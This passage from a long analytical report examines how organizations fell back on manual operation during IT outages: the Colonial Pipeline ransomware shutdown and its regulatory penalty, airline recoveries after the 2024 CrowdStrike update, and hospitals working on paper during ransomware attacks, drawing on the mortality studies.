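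The operations team may have been right that repair was quicker, but the company had no plan for the alternative. Lack of preparation makes H larger, which makes repair the sensible choice. Blount's answer therefore supports the decision managers made that week, but it does not settle whether earlier preparation would have given them a better option.

Blount said he paid the ransom to speed up the repair. The attackers sent a decryption tool, which he said worked "to some degree". Colonial also had good backups, but specialists needed days to go through them. On the first evening Blount did not know how useful the backups would be, so he chose to have both them and the tool. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins Colonial paid.

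The public record is vague about which IT systems the pipeline needed. Blount called them "critical" and said that the company restored them in the first week so that it could restart safely. Seven finance systems did not come back until the week of the hearing, a month after the attack, and fuel had been flowing normally for weeks without them.

On 18 May, a smaller failure in Colonial's customer communications system prevented companies shipping fuel from changing their orders for most of the day, but the pipeline kept running, according to S&P Global's *Colonial Pipeline's customer communications system back online after experiencing problems* (2021). Colonial could evidently manage without that system for several hours, at least when it already had a schedule to follow. A week-long outage might have been harder to manage, because controllers would eventually have run out of instructions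 about whose fuel to send where.

### The workers who had done it before

Blount then told Hawley that many of the people who had once run Colonial and other American infrastructure by hand "are retiring or they are gone", but added, "Fortunately, we still have that last bit of that generation".

By his account, those workers made the partial restart possible. Bainbridge had warned that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, as Colonial was in 2021. Colonial's former manual operators may all have retired by 2031.

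Blount's testimony is useful evidence because he was the head of the company, speaking under oath about a real outage, but it lacks detail. He had joined Colonial in 2017, and in this answer he did not say how many experienced workers remained or how many had run the lines in May. He also did not say that any line stayed shut for lack of a skilled operator. Younger staff might have learned to run a lateral fairly quickly with an experienced colleague on the phone. The main lines would have been harder, and nobody tried to run all of them manually.

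Staff had even less experience with a total shutdown. Blount said the whole pipeline had never been down before, except for a couple of hours around the turn of the year 2000, when companies feared that computers would misread the date. Hurricanes had occasionally stopped parts of it, which gave staff real practice with local shutdowns and restarts.

Blount promised that Colonial would look at its capacity for manual operation. The company already ran emergency drills, including simulated cyberattacks, and he credited decades of training with the fast response. That training evidently helped staff spot a threat, shut down the pipeline and call for help, but moving fuel without SCADA is a different task that needs its own practice.

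### What the rule required

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates pipeline safety. Its control room regulations include one clause on manual operation, 49 CFR 195.446(c)(3), which requires operators to test and verify an internal communication plan that provides adequate means to operate the pipeline manually and safely. They must do this at least once each calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months.

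The rule requires a tested way for people to communicate, but it doesn't specify how much fuel they must be able to move or for how long. A company could pass the test and still have too few people to run its main lines. The test would still show whether field crews and controllers could reach one another without their usual systems, something Maersk's staff had struggled to do.

According to Colonial's documents, the company had no specific plan for manual operation because of the complexity of the system and the "rarity of such events". The pipeline is complex, and it had gone decades without a total shutdown. But rarity is a weak reason to have no plan, because without one, staff can't prepare for an event they never face in their ordinary work. Complexity is a better argument against promising to run the entire system by hand, but it doesn't explain the lack of a plan for the parts that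 staff did run by hand in May 2021.

PHMSA inspected Colonial's control-room procedures and records at four sites between January and November 2020. According to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*, the agency told the company about the alleged violations shortly after the inspections ended. If so, Colonial knew about them several months before the attack. PHMSA issued its formal notice on 5 May 2022, almost a year after the attack. The notice proposed penalties of $986,400 for several probable violations, including a failure to plan adequately for manual shutdown and restart.

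### Did the missing plan make the outage worse?

PHMSA alleged that Colonial had no plan ready for a manual restart and had to work out its approach during the emergency, which delayed the restart and worsened the shortages. Colonial replied that the lack of a plan had not caused any delay. It added that PHMSA's guidance allowed an operator to plan for manual shutdown only, and that 12 earlier inspections had led to no objection.

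The argument about the 12 inspections concerns fairness more than the outage. A company can reasonably complain when a regulator accepts its approach for years and then seeks a penalty for it, but that acceptance does not help operators restart a pipeline manually. If Colonial's account is right, the inspections also failed to establish whether the manual fallback existed.

The argument about guidance leads to the harder question of whether a safe stop is enough. It probably is for the people who live beside a pipeline, because a stopped line is usually safer than one run without its normal instruments. But people who need fuel for an ambulance or a drive to work want the line to keep running. In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins questioned whether PHMSA served the safety purpose of the rules by pushing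 an operator into manual work when the operator would rather assess the situation first. The firm suggested that one could see the penalty as distorting PHMSA's safety role for political ends.

The objection has some merit, since the notice linked a safety rule to the national effects of a fuel shortage. But an operator with a tested plan can still decide to stay shut. Colonial did run lines manually in 2021, and doing that with a rehearsed plan is surely safer than doing it without one.

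The department's account of the outage had also changed. In July 2021 Trottenberg presented the manual deliveries as part of a successful response, supported by PHMSA. She did not mention the 2020 inspections or any delay in her testimony. In its notice ten months later, PHMSA treated poor preparation for manual work as a contributor to the harm. Both accounts can be true, because the manual deliveries could have helped even if they were late and limited.

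A communication plan might have let Colonial start manual work two days earlier. Staff delivered about 360,000 to 480,000 barrels a day once that work began, so by a rough calculation, the earlier start would have added 0.7 to 1 million barrels by 11 May and raised the share of normal flow from 8% to about 15%. That would have helped the towns at the front of the line, but about 85% of the fuel would still have been missing. This estimate may be too high. Crews were drawing on fuel already in the tanks, so an earlier start might only have emptied them sooner. Colonial also spent part of the first two days checking that nobody had damaged the pipe, which it would have had to do even with a plan.

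The missing plan explains much of the shortage only if preparation would have let Colonial run long stretches of its other main lines as well. Neither Colonial nor PHMSA has shown whether that was possible. Colonial says nothing was delayed, but the outage doesn't show what the company would have done if it had been prepared. PHMSA's allegation has the same gap, because it needs an estimate of how much sooner fuel would have moved.

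Colonial and PHMSA settled in September 2023. Under the consent order, Colonial paid $948,400, $38,000 less than PHMSA first proposed. It accepted a finding of violation without admitting the allegations, and agreed to test manual operation in every control room. The order does not establish whether the missing plan lengthened the outage. Official advice to practice manual operation has since gone further than the order.

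## Airlines in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines relied mainly on repairing their computers, as Colonial had done when its managers decided that repair would be quicker than running the whole pipeline without computers. Technicians had to fix most of the crashed machines manually, one at a time.

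American Airlines had largely recovered by the evening of the outage, and United took three days. Delta took until 25 July. It had enough crews to fly its planes, and its technicians could repair computers by hand, but its schedulers could not manually match crews to thousands of flights fast enough.

### The fault

Airlines, banks and hospitals were using CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a program that looks for signs of attack on each computer. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike puts new versions of the program through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, it sends out small files of detection rules so that customers don't have to wait for protection against new attacks. The faulty update was one of these files, number 291.

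According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the error had been in the sensor since February. It caused the crash in four steps:

1. Engineers added a new type of rule, which examines how programs on the same computer pass messages to one another. Its definition listed 21 values to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules of this type all used a wildcard for the 21st value. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up.
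3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific 21st value. An automatic checker approved them, because its designers had assumed that the sensor would supply all 21.
4. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. The code had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list, so it tried to use an invalid memory address, and Windows crashed.

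Several ordinary precautions would have prevented the crash, such as counting the values when engineers built the program or testing a rule with a real 21st value. CrowdStrike has since added both. It had also released the file without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines receives an update before the rest. Far fewer machines would have crashed if it had used one.

### Repairing the machines

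CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirmed that Linux and Mac computers were safe because they don't use file 291. Windows computers that were offline for the whole 78 minutes were also safe. Withdrawing the file did little to fix machines that had already crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, to catch malicious software that also starts early. On an affected machine, it read the bad file again, and Windows usually crashed before the machine could download the corrected one. Some computers downloaded it after repeated restarts, but most needed a person to fix them.

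To repair a computer, a technician started it in a recovery mode that does not load CrowdStrike's sensor, deleted the faulty file and restarted. But many companies encrypt their disks, and the technician then needed a 48-digit recovery key for each machine. Companies often kept those keys on a Windows server, which had crashed too. Maersk's emergency team had a similar problem with phone numbers in 2017.

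Repairing the computers by hand is slow, but technicians can work in parallel, so twice as many people can finish in about half the time. United repaired more than 26,000 devices this way. If each repair took 15 minutes, which is a guess, the total would be 6,500 hours of work, or 13 hours for a team of 500 and six and a half for a team of 1,000. Travel between airports and missing recovery keys would add to that.

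The worldwide figures also suggest that manual repair worked well. By the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The count includes computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service was probably somewhat lower.

### American, United and Delta

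All three airlines halted flights on 19 July. The figures below come mainly from Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*.

| Airline | Canceled flights | Back to near-normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| American | 51 on 20 July, not counting regional flights | Evening of 19 July |
| United | 1,400 to 1,500 in total | 22 July |
| Delta | About 7,000 in total, including regional flights | 25 July |

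American's figure understates its outage because it leaves out the first day. The large difference between United and Delta is more reliable. Delta also delayed more than 10,000 flights over five days, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*.

Early reports said Delta's problems affected about half a million passengers, but the airline later put the number at 1.3 million. That figure probably includes people on delayed flights or with missed connections, because 1.3 million passengers across 7,000 canceled flights would be 186 per flight, more than many of those planes can hold. Delta put its loss at about $500 million, which is roughly the $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs that Gizmodo reported, minus the $50 million Delta saved on fuel.

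Delta still flew most of its schedule. Assuming that it and its regional partners would normally have operated 4,000 to 5,000 flights a day, it canceled between 28% and 35% of them over the five days. Many of the remaining flights relied on software that was working, so they can't all be credited to manual fallback. Nobody has published the number of flights that Delta's schedulers crewed by hand.

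Delta attributed its slow recovery partly to its heavy use of Windows. It said that 60% of its most important applications, along with their backups, ran on Windows, and that it had to reset 40,000 servers in person. The same fault could therefore disable both an application and its backup, a common-cause failure.

The number of machines explains only part of the difference. Delta's 40,000 servers were about one and a half times United's 26,000 devices, but Delta canceled almost five times as many flights. If each machine took 15 minutes to repair, 1,000 people would need 10 hours to repair Delta's and six and a half to repair United's. Servers can take longer than gate computers and need more specialized staff. Delta also said during the outage that its applications needed extra time to synchronize with one another after the repairs. Even so, these differences seem too small to account for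 an extra three days.

American credited its crew-tracking software. Robert Isom, its chief executive, told investors that during a disruption an airline has to track its planes and crews and act quickly so that it can still recover. He said American had built technology for this and had taken precautions early. His account is plausible, but it is brief and describes his own company's success. Daniel Stecher, an executive at an airline software firm, told Travel Weekly that chance could also have mattered, such as whether an experienced person was on shift that night. Three airlines in one outage are too few to separate these explanations.

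### Why Delta's recovery stalled

On 22 July, three days after the crash, Delta said that its crews were fully staffed and ready to work, but that the system for putting a full crew in the right place for each flight needed the most time and manual support. The crew-tracking tool was running again by then, but it could not keep up with the backlog of changes. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline had lost track of where its crews were.

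A single canceled flight creates several scheduling problems. Suppose a plane was due to fly from Atlanta to Detroit and then on to Boston, but the first flight is canceled. The pilots are still in Atlanta, so the flight to Boston has nobody to fly it. The cabin crew may have been due to join a different plane in Detroit, which now also has to wait. To find replacements, a scheduler has to check where people are, which aircraft the pilots can fly, how long everyone has been on duty and when they last rested. By the time the scheduler reaches a pilot by phone, that pilot may have run out of legal working hours.

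The number of ways to assign crews to flights grows very quickly with the number of flights. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign 10 crews to 10 flights. Experienced schedulers can skip most of these because they are obviously wrong, but every choice they make limits the choices left for other flights. A skilled team with a phone and a whiteboard can probably find a workable schedule for a few dozen flights, but with thousands of flights the situation changes faster than people can write it down.

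Adding schedulers therefore helps much less than adding repair technicians. Crew scheduling, unlike laptop repair, is what Perrow calls tightly coupled. Two schedulers working from separate lists may assign the same pilot to two flights. To avoid that, they need a shared record of where everyone is, which Delta had lost. An airline can divide the work by airport or type of aircraft, but planes and crews move between airports all day, so the teams still have to keep one another informed.

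Delta's schedulers may have been able to assign a crew by hand. As at Maersk, the accounts of the outage point to missing information more than lost skill. But Maersk's clerks could take one order without knowing much about the next, while Delta's schedulers needed accurate information about much of the airline.

### When a backlog creates more work

The backlog formula treats demand, D, and the restored system's capacity, R, as fixed, but a backlog of crew changes creates more of them. While a change waits in the queue, the schedule is wrong, and someone may send a plane to a gate where no crew is waiting. That flight is then late or canceled, which requires more crew changes.

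Let B be the number of overdue changes, and let k be the number of new changes that each overdue one causes per hour. The backlog grows when:

D + k × B > R

This is the same as:

B > (R − D) ÷ k

As an invented example, suppose ordinary flying produces 600 changes an hour, the tool can process 1,000, and each overdue change causes 0.06 new ones an hour. The tool can then handle 400 extra changes an hour, so the tipping point is 400 ÷ 0.06, or about 6,700 overdue changes.

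| Overdue changes | New changes an hour | What happens to the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 840 | Falls by 160 an hour |
| 6,000 | 960 | Falls by 40 an hour |
| 8,000 | 1,080 | Rises by 80 an hour |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | Rises by 200 an hour |

With 8,000 changes overdue, the airline falls further behind even with the tool working at full speed. Two airlines with the same software and the same fault could therefore have very different recoveries if one restarted with 6,000 changes overdue and the other with 8,000. This would fit Isom's advice to act early and explain why Delta's troubles continued after the tool came back, but Delta has not published the figures needed to test it. Alternatively, incomplete data may have slowed the tool enough to cause the delay without any such feedback.

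An airline past the tipping point can recover by flying less. If managers cancel enough flights in advance to cut ordinary changes from 600 an hour to 300, the tipping point rises to about 11,700, and a backlog of 8,000 starts to fall by 220 an hour. The cancellations must come early enough for crews to stay where they are, or the cancellations will just add to the queue. This kind of degraded operation frees up capacity for recovery, but it means canceling flights the airline might have been able to operate.

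Southwest Airlines had to match crews to planes by hand in December 2022, after a winter storm scattered its crews. Its scheduling software was running but could not process so many changes. Crew members waited for hours on the phone to report where they were. Andrew Watterson, the chief operating officer, said schedulers came close to finishing more than once before new disruptions undid their work. Southwest then cut its schedule to about a third for several days to get people back in position. It canceled nearly 17,000 flights, more than twice as many as Delta did in 2024, and later agreed to a $140 million settlement with the US Department of Transportation. The department has since waived an $11 million fine that was part of the settlement (Shepardson, 2026, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike outage*). Since no faulty update was involved, the limits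 of manual crew scheduling can't be specific to Windows or CrowdStrike.

### Delta against CrowdStrike and Microsoft

Nobody disputes that CrowdStrike's file crashed Delta's computers. The companies disagree about who is responsible for the five days of cancellations that followed.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. It accused the firm of causing a "global catastrophe" by cutting corners on testing, as quoted in ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. It also complained that CrowdStrike had installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent and without a staged rollout, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day, blaming Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations and accusing the airline of failing to modernize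 "antiquated" IT, Security Management reported. In August, Microsoft's lawyer had also written that Delta, unlike its competitors, had apparently not updated its systems.

CrowdStrike's own analysis supports much of what Delta alleges about the cause. CrowdStrike acknowledged that it should release files like the faulty one in stages, and its tests had missed a mismatch that crashed ordinary computers. But American and United were hit by the same fault and recovered much sooner, which supports CrowdStrike's argument about the length of the outage. Delta may be partly right about how the outage started, and CrowdStrike about why it lasted so long.

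The accusation about old technology is harder to assess. Bob Mann, an airline consultant, told Travel Weekly that crew-tracking systems are among the oldest that airlines use. If that is true across the industry, age alone cannot explain why Delta did worse than its rivals. Mann added that an airline can't easily replace such a system while operating thousands of flights a day. Microsoft also had a clear interest in blaming something other than Windows.

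A Delta executive said in 2023 that the IT services firm Kyndryl, not Microsoft, serviced the crew-tracking system. Delta still holds CrowdStrike responsible for that system's failure, because the disruption flooded it with incomplete data. That argument is reasonable, but the failure also suggests that the system was a weak point whatever the trigger, since a severe storm can also cause many changes at once.

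The companies also disagree about offers of help. According to Fortune (2024), Bastian said that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said its chief executive, George Kurtz, had contacted Bastian personally and received no answer. More technicians could have repaired servers faster, but they would have been much less useful for finding pilots unless they could also fix the crew-tracking tool.

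On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, but dismissed its fraud claim over statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its claims under product liability and consumer protection law. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasized the claims it had lost.

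Ellerbe cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer. Judges generally assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so citing the allegation was not a finding against CrowdStrike. But the technical analysis makes it credible, because an ordinary Windows computer running the affected sensor would probably have crashed soon after receiving the file.

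Even if Delta wins, it might recover much less than $500 million. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity specialist, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind. Delta's claim of gross negligence matters because courts are often unwilling to enforce such limits when a company has been grossly negligent.

In June 2026, the case was still in discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence (CrowdStrike, 2026), and a trial before 2027 looks unlikely. CrowdStrike's suit against Delta was also pending, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but a federal court dismissed their case in June 2025. CrowdStrike explained that US law bars state-law claims related to airline services, even when passengers sue a supplier instead of the airline.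 An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

The Department of Transportation opened an investigation of Delta within days of the outage, partly to find out why the airline took longer than others to recover. It decided in November 2025 to close the case without a penalty, and the decision became public the following June. The department's statement covered refunds, baggage and help for passengers with disabilities, but not the failure of Delta's crew-tracking system. Evidence from the lawsuits may now offer the best chance of a detailed public account of why that system stalled.

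## Hospitals working on paper

The update that crashed Delta's computers also hit US hospitals. Hospitals are probably better prepared than airlines to carry on by hand, because they have written downtime procedures that staff use whenever a record system goes offline for a few hours.

A ransomware attack can shut down a hospital's computer systems for weeks. The best study of these attacks estimates that they cause about 1.3 extra deaths per 100 Medicare patients already in the hospital when an attack begins. Medicare is the US federal insurance program mainly for people 65 and older.

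### Downtime procedures

A hospital's electronic health record holds each patient's history, medications, test results and doctors' orders. When it fails, nurses chart on paper forms and doctors write orders by hand. Nurses give drugs using a medication list printed earlier or a copy on an offline computer. Laboratory staff phone urgent results to the ward and send the rest by runner. If working on paper is too slow to be safe, managers cancel planned surgery and divert ambulances to other hospitals.

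Doctors writing orders by hand have to remember details that the software normally prompts them for. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes how the largest health system in Massachusetts redesigned its paper forms after 45,000 of its computers crashed. The new form replaces a blank space with separate boxes for the drug, dose, concentration, time and reasons to withhold the drug. Each clinical area also has a computer that regularly saves important records to its own disk, so staff can read them if the network fails. That computer would not help in another CrowdStrike outage if it ran the same security software and crashed too.

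Test results are a bigger problem than orders. Paul Biddinger, the system's head of preparedness, said that hospitals run thousands of tests a day, too many for staff to report by phone.

These methods suit short outages. Paxton (2021) reported that the laboratory at the University of Vermont Medical Center expected to be without computers for eight hours at most. Staff would phone through critical results, leave everything else until the system returned, and then work hard to enter it. The hospital's drills assumed an outage of no more than 12 hours, according to Report on Patient Privacy (2022).

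### What US rules require

The security rule under HIPAA, the US law on health data, requires hospitals to have a contingency plan. According to the federal health department (HHS, 2018), the plan must cover backing up data, restoring lost data and operating in an emergency mode. The stated purpose of that mode is to maintain the functions that protect health data, so a hospital could comply without showing that it can run an operating room on paper.

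The rule is also fairly lenient about practice. Petronella Technology Group's *HIPAA Contingency Plan 45 CFR 164.308(a)(7)* lists periodic testing as "addressable", meaning a hospital may do something else if it documents why testing would be unreasonable.

Medicare sets separate conditions for the hospitals it pays. *42 CFR § 482.15* (2018) requires a hospital to have emergency policies and procedures based on an emergency plan. Hospitals must also hold two exercises a year, but they can rehearse a flood instead of a computer failure. Neither rule specifies how many patients a hospital must be able to treat on paper, or for how long. The federal rule on running pipelines by hand has the same gap.

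### The CrowdStrike update in hospitals

No US agency monitors hospital computer failures as they happen. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) looked for these failures over the internet. Many hospital systems have a public internet address, and a working system responds when another computer contacts it. The researchers at the University of California, San Diego were already scanning these addresses for signs of ransomware.

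The researchers used two kinds of scan. One tried each hospital's internet addresses every three hours and counted the responses. They recorded a disruption when the count moved at least two standard deviations from its level over the previous two weeks. The other scan contacted the endpoints through which outside software requests patient records, and it ran every two and a half hours.

The study covered 2,232 hospitals, all in organizations that use record software from Epic, a large US supplier. On 19 July 2024, 759 of them (34%) showed a disruption. The address scans alone detected 460, the endpoint scans alone detected 206, and both detected the other 93. Among the disruptions detected by the address scans, 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. The median endpoint outage lasted 5.1 hours.

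Four researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 failed services did, mostly by visiting its web address and reading the page's code.

| Type of service | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | 22% | Fetal monitoring, access to scans |
| Operational | 169 | 15% | Staff schedules |
| Research | 58 | 5% | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant or unknown | 631 | 57% | Alumni pages, services nobody could identify |

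The 22% could be too low, because some of the unidentified services may have served patients. The scans would also have missed bedside computers that crashed behind a hospital's firewall.

CrowdStrike rejected the study in a statement to Wired in July 2025. It objected that the researchers had not confirmed their findings with any of the hospitals, or checked whether the affected networks used Windows or CrowdStrike's software. It also pointed out that Microsoft's Azure cloud service had a separate outage at about the same time.

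The first two objections are fair. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that an unresponsive endpoint doesn't prove that doctors lost access to the record behind it. The 759 hospitals therefore had a visible disruption that day, but CrowdStrike didn't necessarily cause every disruption. The day was still unusual, with 128 endpoint failures compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before. The Azure outage probably explains only some of the disruptions, because it mainly affected one region in the central United States and the disrupted hospitals were spread across the country.

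The study did not measure harm to patients. Most of the outages it found were short enough for an ordinary downtime plan.

### Ransomware and deaths in the hospital

The evidence on longer outages comes mainly from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a list of ransomware attacks to Medicare claims. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

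Hospitals' patient volume fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the draft, emergency arrivals by ambulance fell by 26% and outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%.

Hospitals kept about 80% of their patients, much as Maersk kept about 80% of its containers, and the figure needs similar caution. It averages severe attacks with others that barely disrupted care, so it doesn't measure what a hospital can do on paper. It also comes from claims, which show only what hospitals billed. Vermont's laboratory sent no bills for weeks and never charged for some tests, so part of the apparent fall in patients may be unbilled care. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and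 colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by only about 6% a day during the 2017 ransomware attack on England's health service.

Deaths are harder to study. Patients who are in the hospital on the day of an attack tend to be sicker than those who went home in the weeks before, because long stays are more likely to overlap with it. Simply comparing the two groups would blame the attack for deaths that would have happened anyway. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at comparison hospitals and subtracted it:

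Effect = (death rate of patients still admitted − death rate of patients already discharged) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at comparison hospitals

Neprash and colleagues also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients. They ran the analysis twice, comparing the attacked hospitals once with similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state and once with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. The estimates below come from their appendix, and the 95% ranges are calculated from its standard errors.

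| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% range | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, same state | 3.7% | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 | 34% |
| Attacked later | 3.6% | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 | 38% |

The relative increases of 34% and 38% probably overstate the added risk. They use the average death rate for the study's patients as the baseline, but patients still in the hospital on the day of an attack were more likely to die even without one. Their expected death rate was around 6%, by a rough calculation from the appendix, which would make the relative increase closer to 20% or 25% for the same number of extra deaths.

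That number is uncertain too. Without the two largest attacks, the first estimate falls slightly to 1.15, and its 95% range just includes zero. In the draft it was only 0.77, with a p-value of 0.07, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how the researchers ran the analysis. However, the draft found larger increases, of 1.3 to 1.9 deaths per 100, in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption itself was killing people.

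The draft found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who would have died soon after going home may instead have died in the hospital during an attack, perhaps because staff could not arrange their discharge. Or the 30-day figure, which includes many more deaths, may be too noisy to show the effect. If the first explanation accounts for most of the increase in hospital deaths, the attacks mainly changed where people died.

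Estimates imply that cyberattacks on hospitals killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the whole period, or about one a month, according to Straw, Kumar and colleagues' (2026) review of 59 studies, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. The true total is probably higher, because the claims data leave out everyone without traditional Medicare.

Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom attacked hospitals could not treat. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at those nearby hospitals. But a smaller study in the review by Straw and colleagues found that the share of cardiac arrest patients who recovered well fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals next to one under attack. A rate of 4.5% could mean one patient in 22, so a few cases could have changed the result.

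### A month without computers in Vermont

On 28 October 2020, ransomware encrypted the files on more than 1,300 servers at the University of Vermont Medical Center and left malicious software on more than 5,000 computers. The electronic health record was undamaged, but staff took it offline as a precaution (Leffler, 2023, *Written testimony*). Stephen Leffler, the hospital's president, told the U.S. Congress that the hospital could not close because no other hospital in Vermont offers the same specialist care.

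The phones ran over the internet, so they failed too. Staff bought every walkie-talkie at a Best Buy. Administrators carried laboratory results to the wards. The main laboratory runs about 8,000 tests a day, according to WHYY's *As hospitals cope with a COVID-19 surge, cyber threats loom*. By the second day, a conference room held a six-inch pile of results, which medical students filed.

The laboratory had practiced its downtime procedures regularly, but never for a month-long outage. Most of its printers needed the network, so people printed forms at home. Doctors, who were used to finding results on a screen, would take away a paper copy and later phone to ask for another. The laboratory posted "bouncers" at its door to turn away samples with incomplete forms. It also could not print reference ranges, which show a doctor whether a result is normal. Those were on an outside company's server,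 so staff put up codes around the hospital that doctors could scan with their phones to see the ranges.

The clinics could work from a separate copy of the hospital's appointments, but it covered only the next three days. By the following Monday, nobody knew which patients were coming or why. Leffler went on the news to ask patients to bring whatever medical information they had.

He told Congress that the hospital had safely delivered hundreds of babies and performed heart and trauma surgery while working on paper. His testimony is good evidence that essential care continued, though he was describing his own hospital and gave no death or error rates. The hospital had also postponed other care, and the doctors and nurses who were freed up helped check the paper system. Senior clinicians met up to twice a day to decide which patients could wait and which should go to hospitals in other states.

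Cancer patients did worse. Staff sent hundreds of them away and tried to reconstruct complex chemotherapy plans from memory, according to 24x7, a trade magazine summarizing a New York Times report. Two weeks into the outage, Vermont Public's *Some patients see delays as UVM Medical Center works to recover* (2020) described delays for several seriously ill people. Radiotherapy stopped even though the scanner and treatment-planning software still worked, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper by medical physicists.

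During the outage, doctors could still see some recent notes through a statewide records service, and after two weeks the hospital restored a read-only copy of its own records, according to Vascular Specialist's *System outage alert*. Leffler said the full record was down for 28 days, but Paxton dated the outage from 28 October to 22 November, which is 25 days. The hospital restored the last of its roughly 600 applications in early January.

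The laboratory never cleared its backlog. Its paper results filled 10 or 12 filing cabinets, and entering them all would have taken well over a year because the staff had almost no spare capacity beyond their normal work. Doctors might also have mistaken an old result, once entered, for a new one. The laboratory therefore entered the most important results, such as tissue reports, and left many of the others on paper.

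### Staff who have never worked on paper

Many of Vermont's younger doctors had never written an order by hand, and older colleagues had to teach them. At Mass General Brigham, Biddinger's "guesstimate" was that "maybe half" of the staff had never really worked on paper. The rest of the evidence is also anecdotal. Researchers do not seem to have compared the errors of doctors who trained on paper with those of doctors who trained on screens.

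These doctors had never learned to use paper forms, so their case is closer to Bainbridge's worry about later recruits than to experts losing a skill through disuse. The gap seems fairly easy to close while somebody is around to teach, because a doctor who knows which drug to give can learn in minutes how to fill in a form. Vermont could rely on its older doctors in 2020, much as Colonial relied on its older pipeline workers a year later.

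Losing the software's checks is probably more dangerous. A computer can warn a doctor about an allergy or block an impossible dose, but a paper form can't. One study in the review by Straw and colleagues found that staff who missed an allergy at admission were unlikely to notice it later on the ward. Older doctors are exposed to this too, because even staff who remember paper have never used it for today's volume of work. Christina Wojewoda, who runs Vermont's microbiology laboratory, pointed out that hospitals now produce far more information about each patient than in the paper era.

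### How long paper holds

Hospitals that resort to downtime procedures after a successful attack use them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage. That is about 50 times as long as Vermont's drills assumed. A hospital can clearly run on paper for a shift. Vermont's experience suggests that it can handle births, emergencies and urgent surgery on paper for about a month if it cuts other care and brings in many extra people.

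The first services to fail are those that need a machine to receive data, because a person carrying paper can't replace the connection. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reported that radiotherapy stopped in every public department when an attack shut down Ireland's health computers in 2021. Phones and paging can fail at the same time. Test results start to pile up within a day or two, and clinics struggle once their saved appointments run out. Chemotherapy is also disrupted early. In one study that Straw and colleagues reviewed, infusion visits initially fell by 63%.

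Other harm builds up slowly. During and after one attack, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in the hospital rose from 2.1% to 3.1%, according to the same review. Nurses had kept working on paper, but the care they gave was apparently slightly worse.

Hospitals hit by a cyberattack also depend on nearby hospitals to take patients they can't treat. That works when only one hospital in an area is down. On the morning of the CrowdStrike update, a third of the hospitals that Tully and colleagues tracked had trouble at once. If the outage had lasted a month, many of them might have had nowhere to send patients.

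## Manual operation that worked, and drills that preserve it

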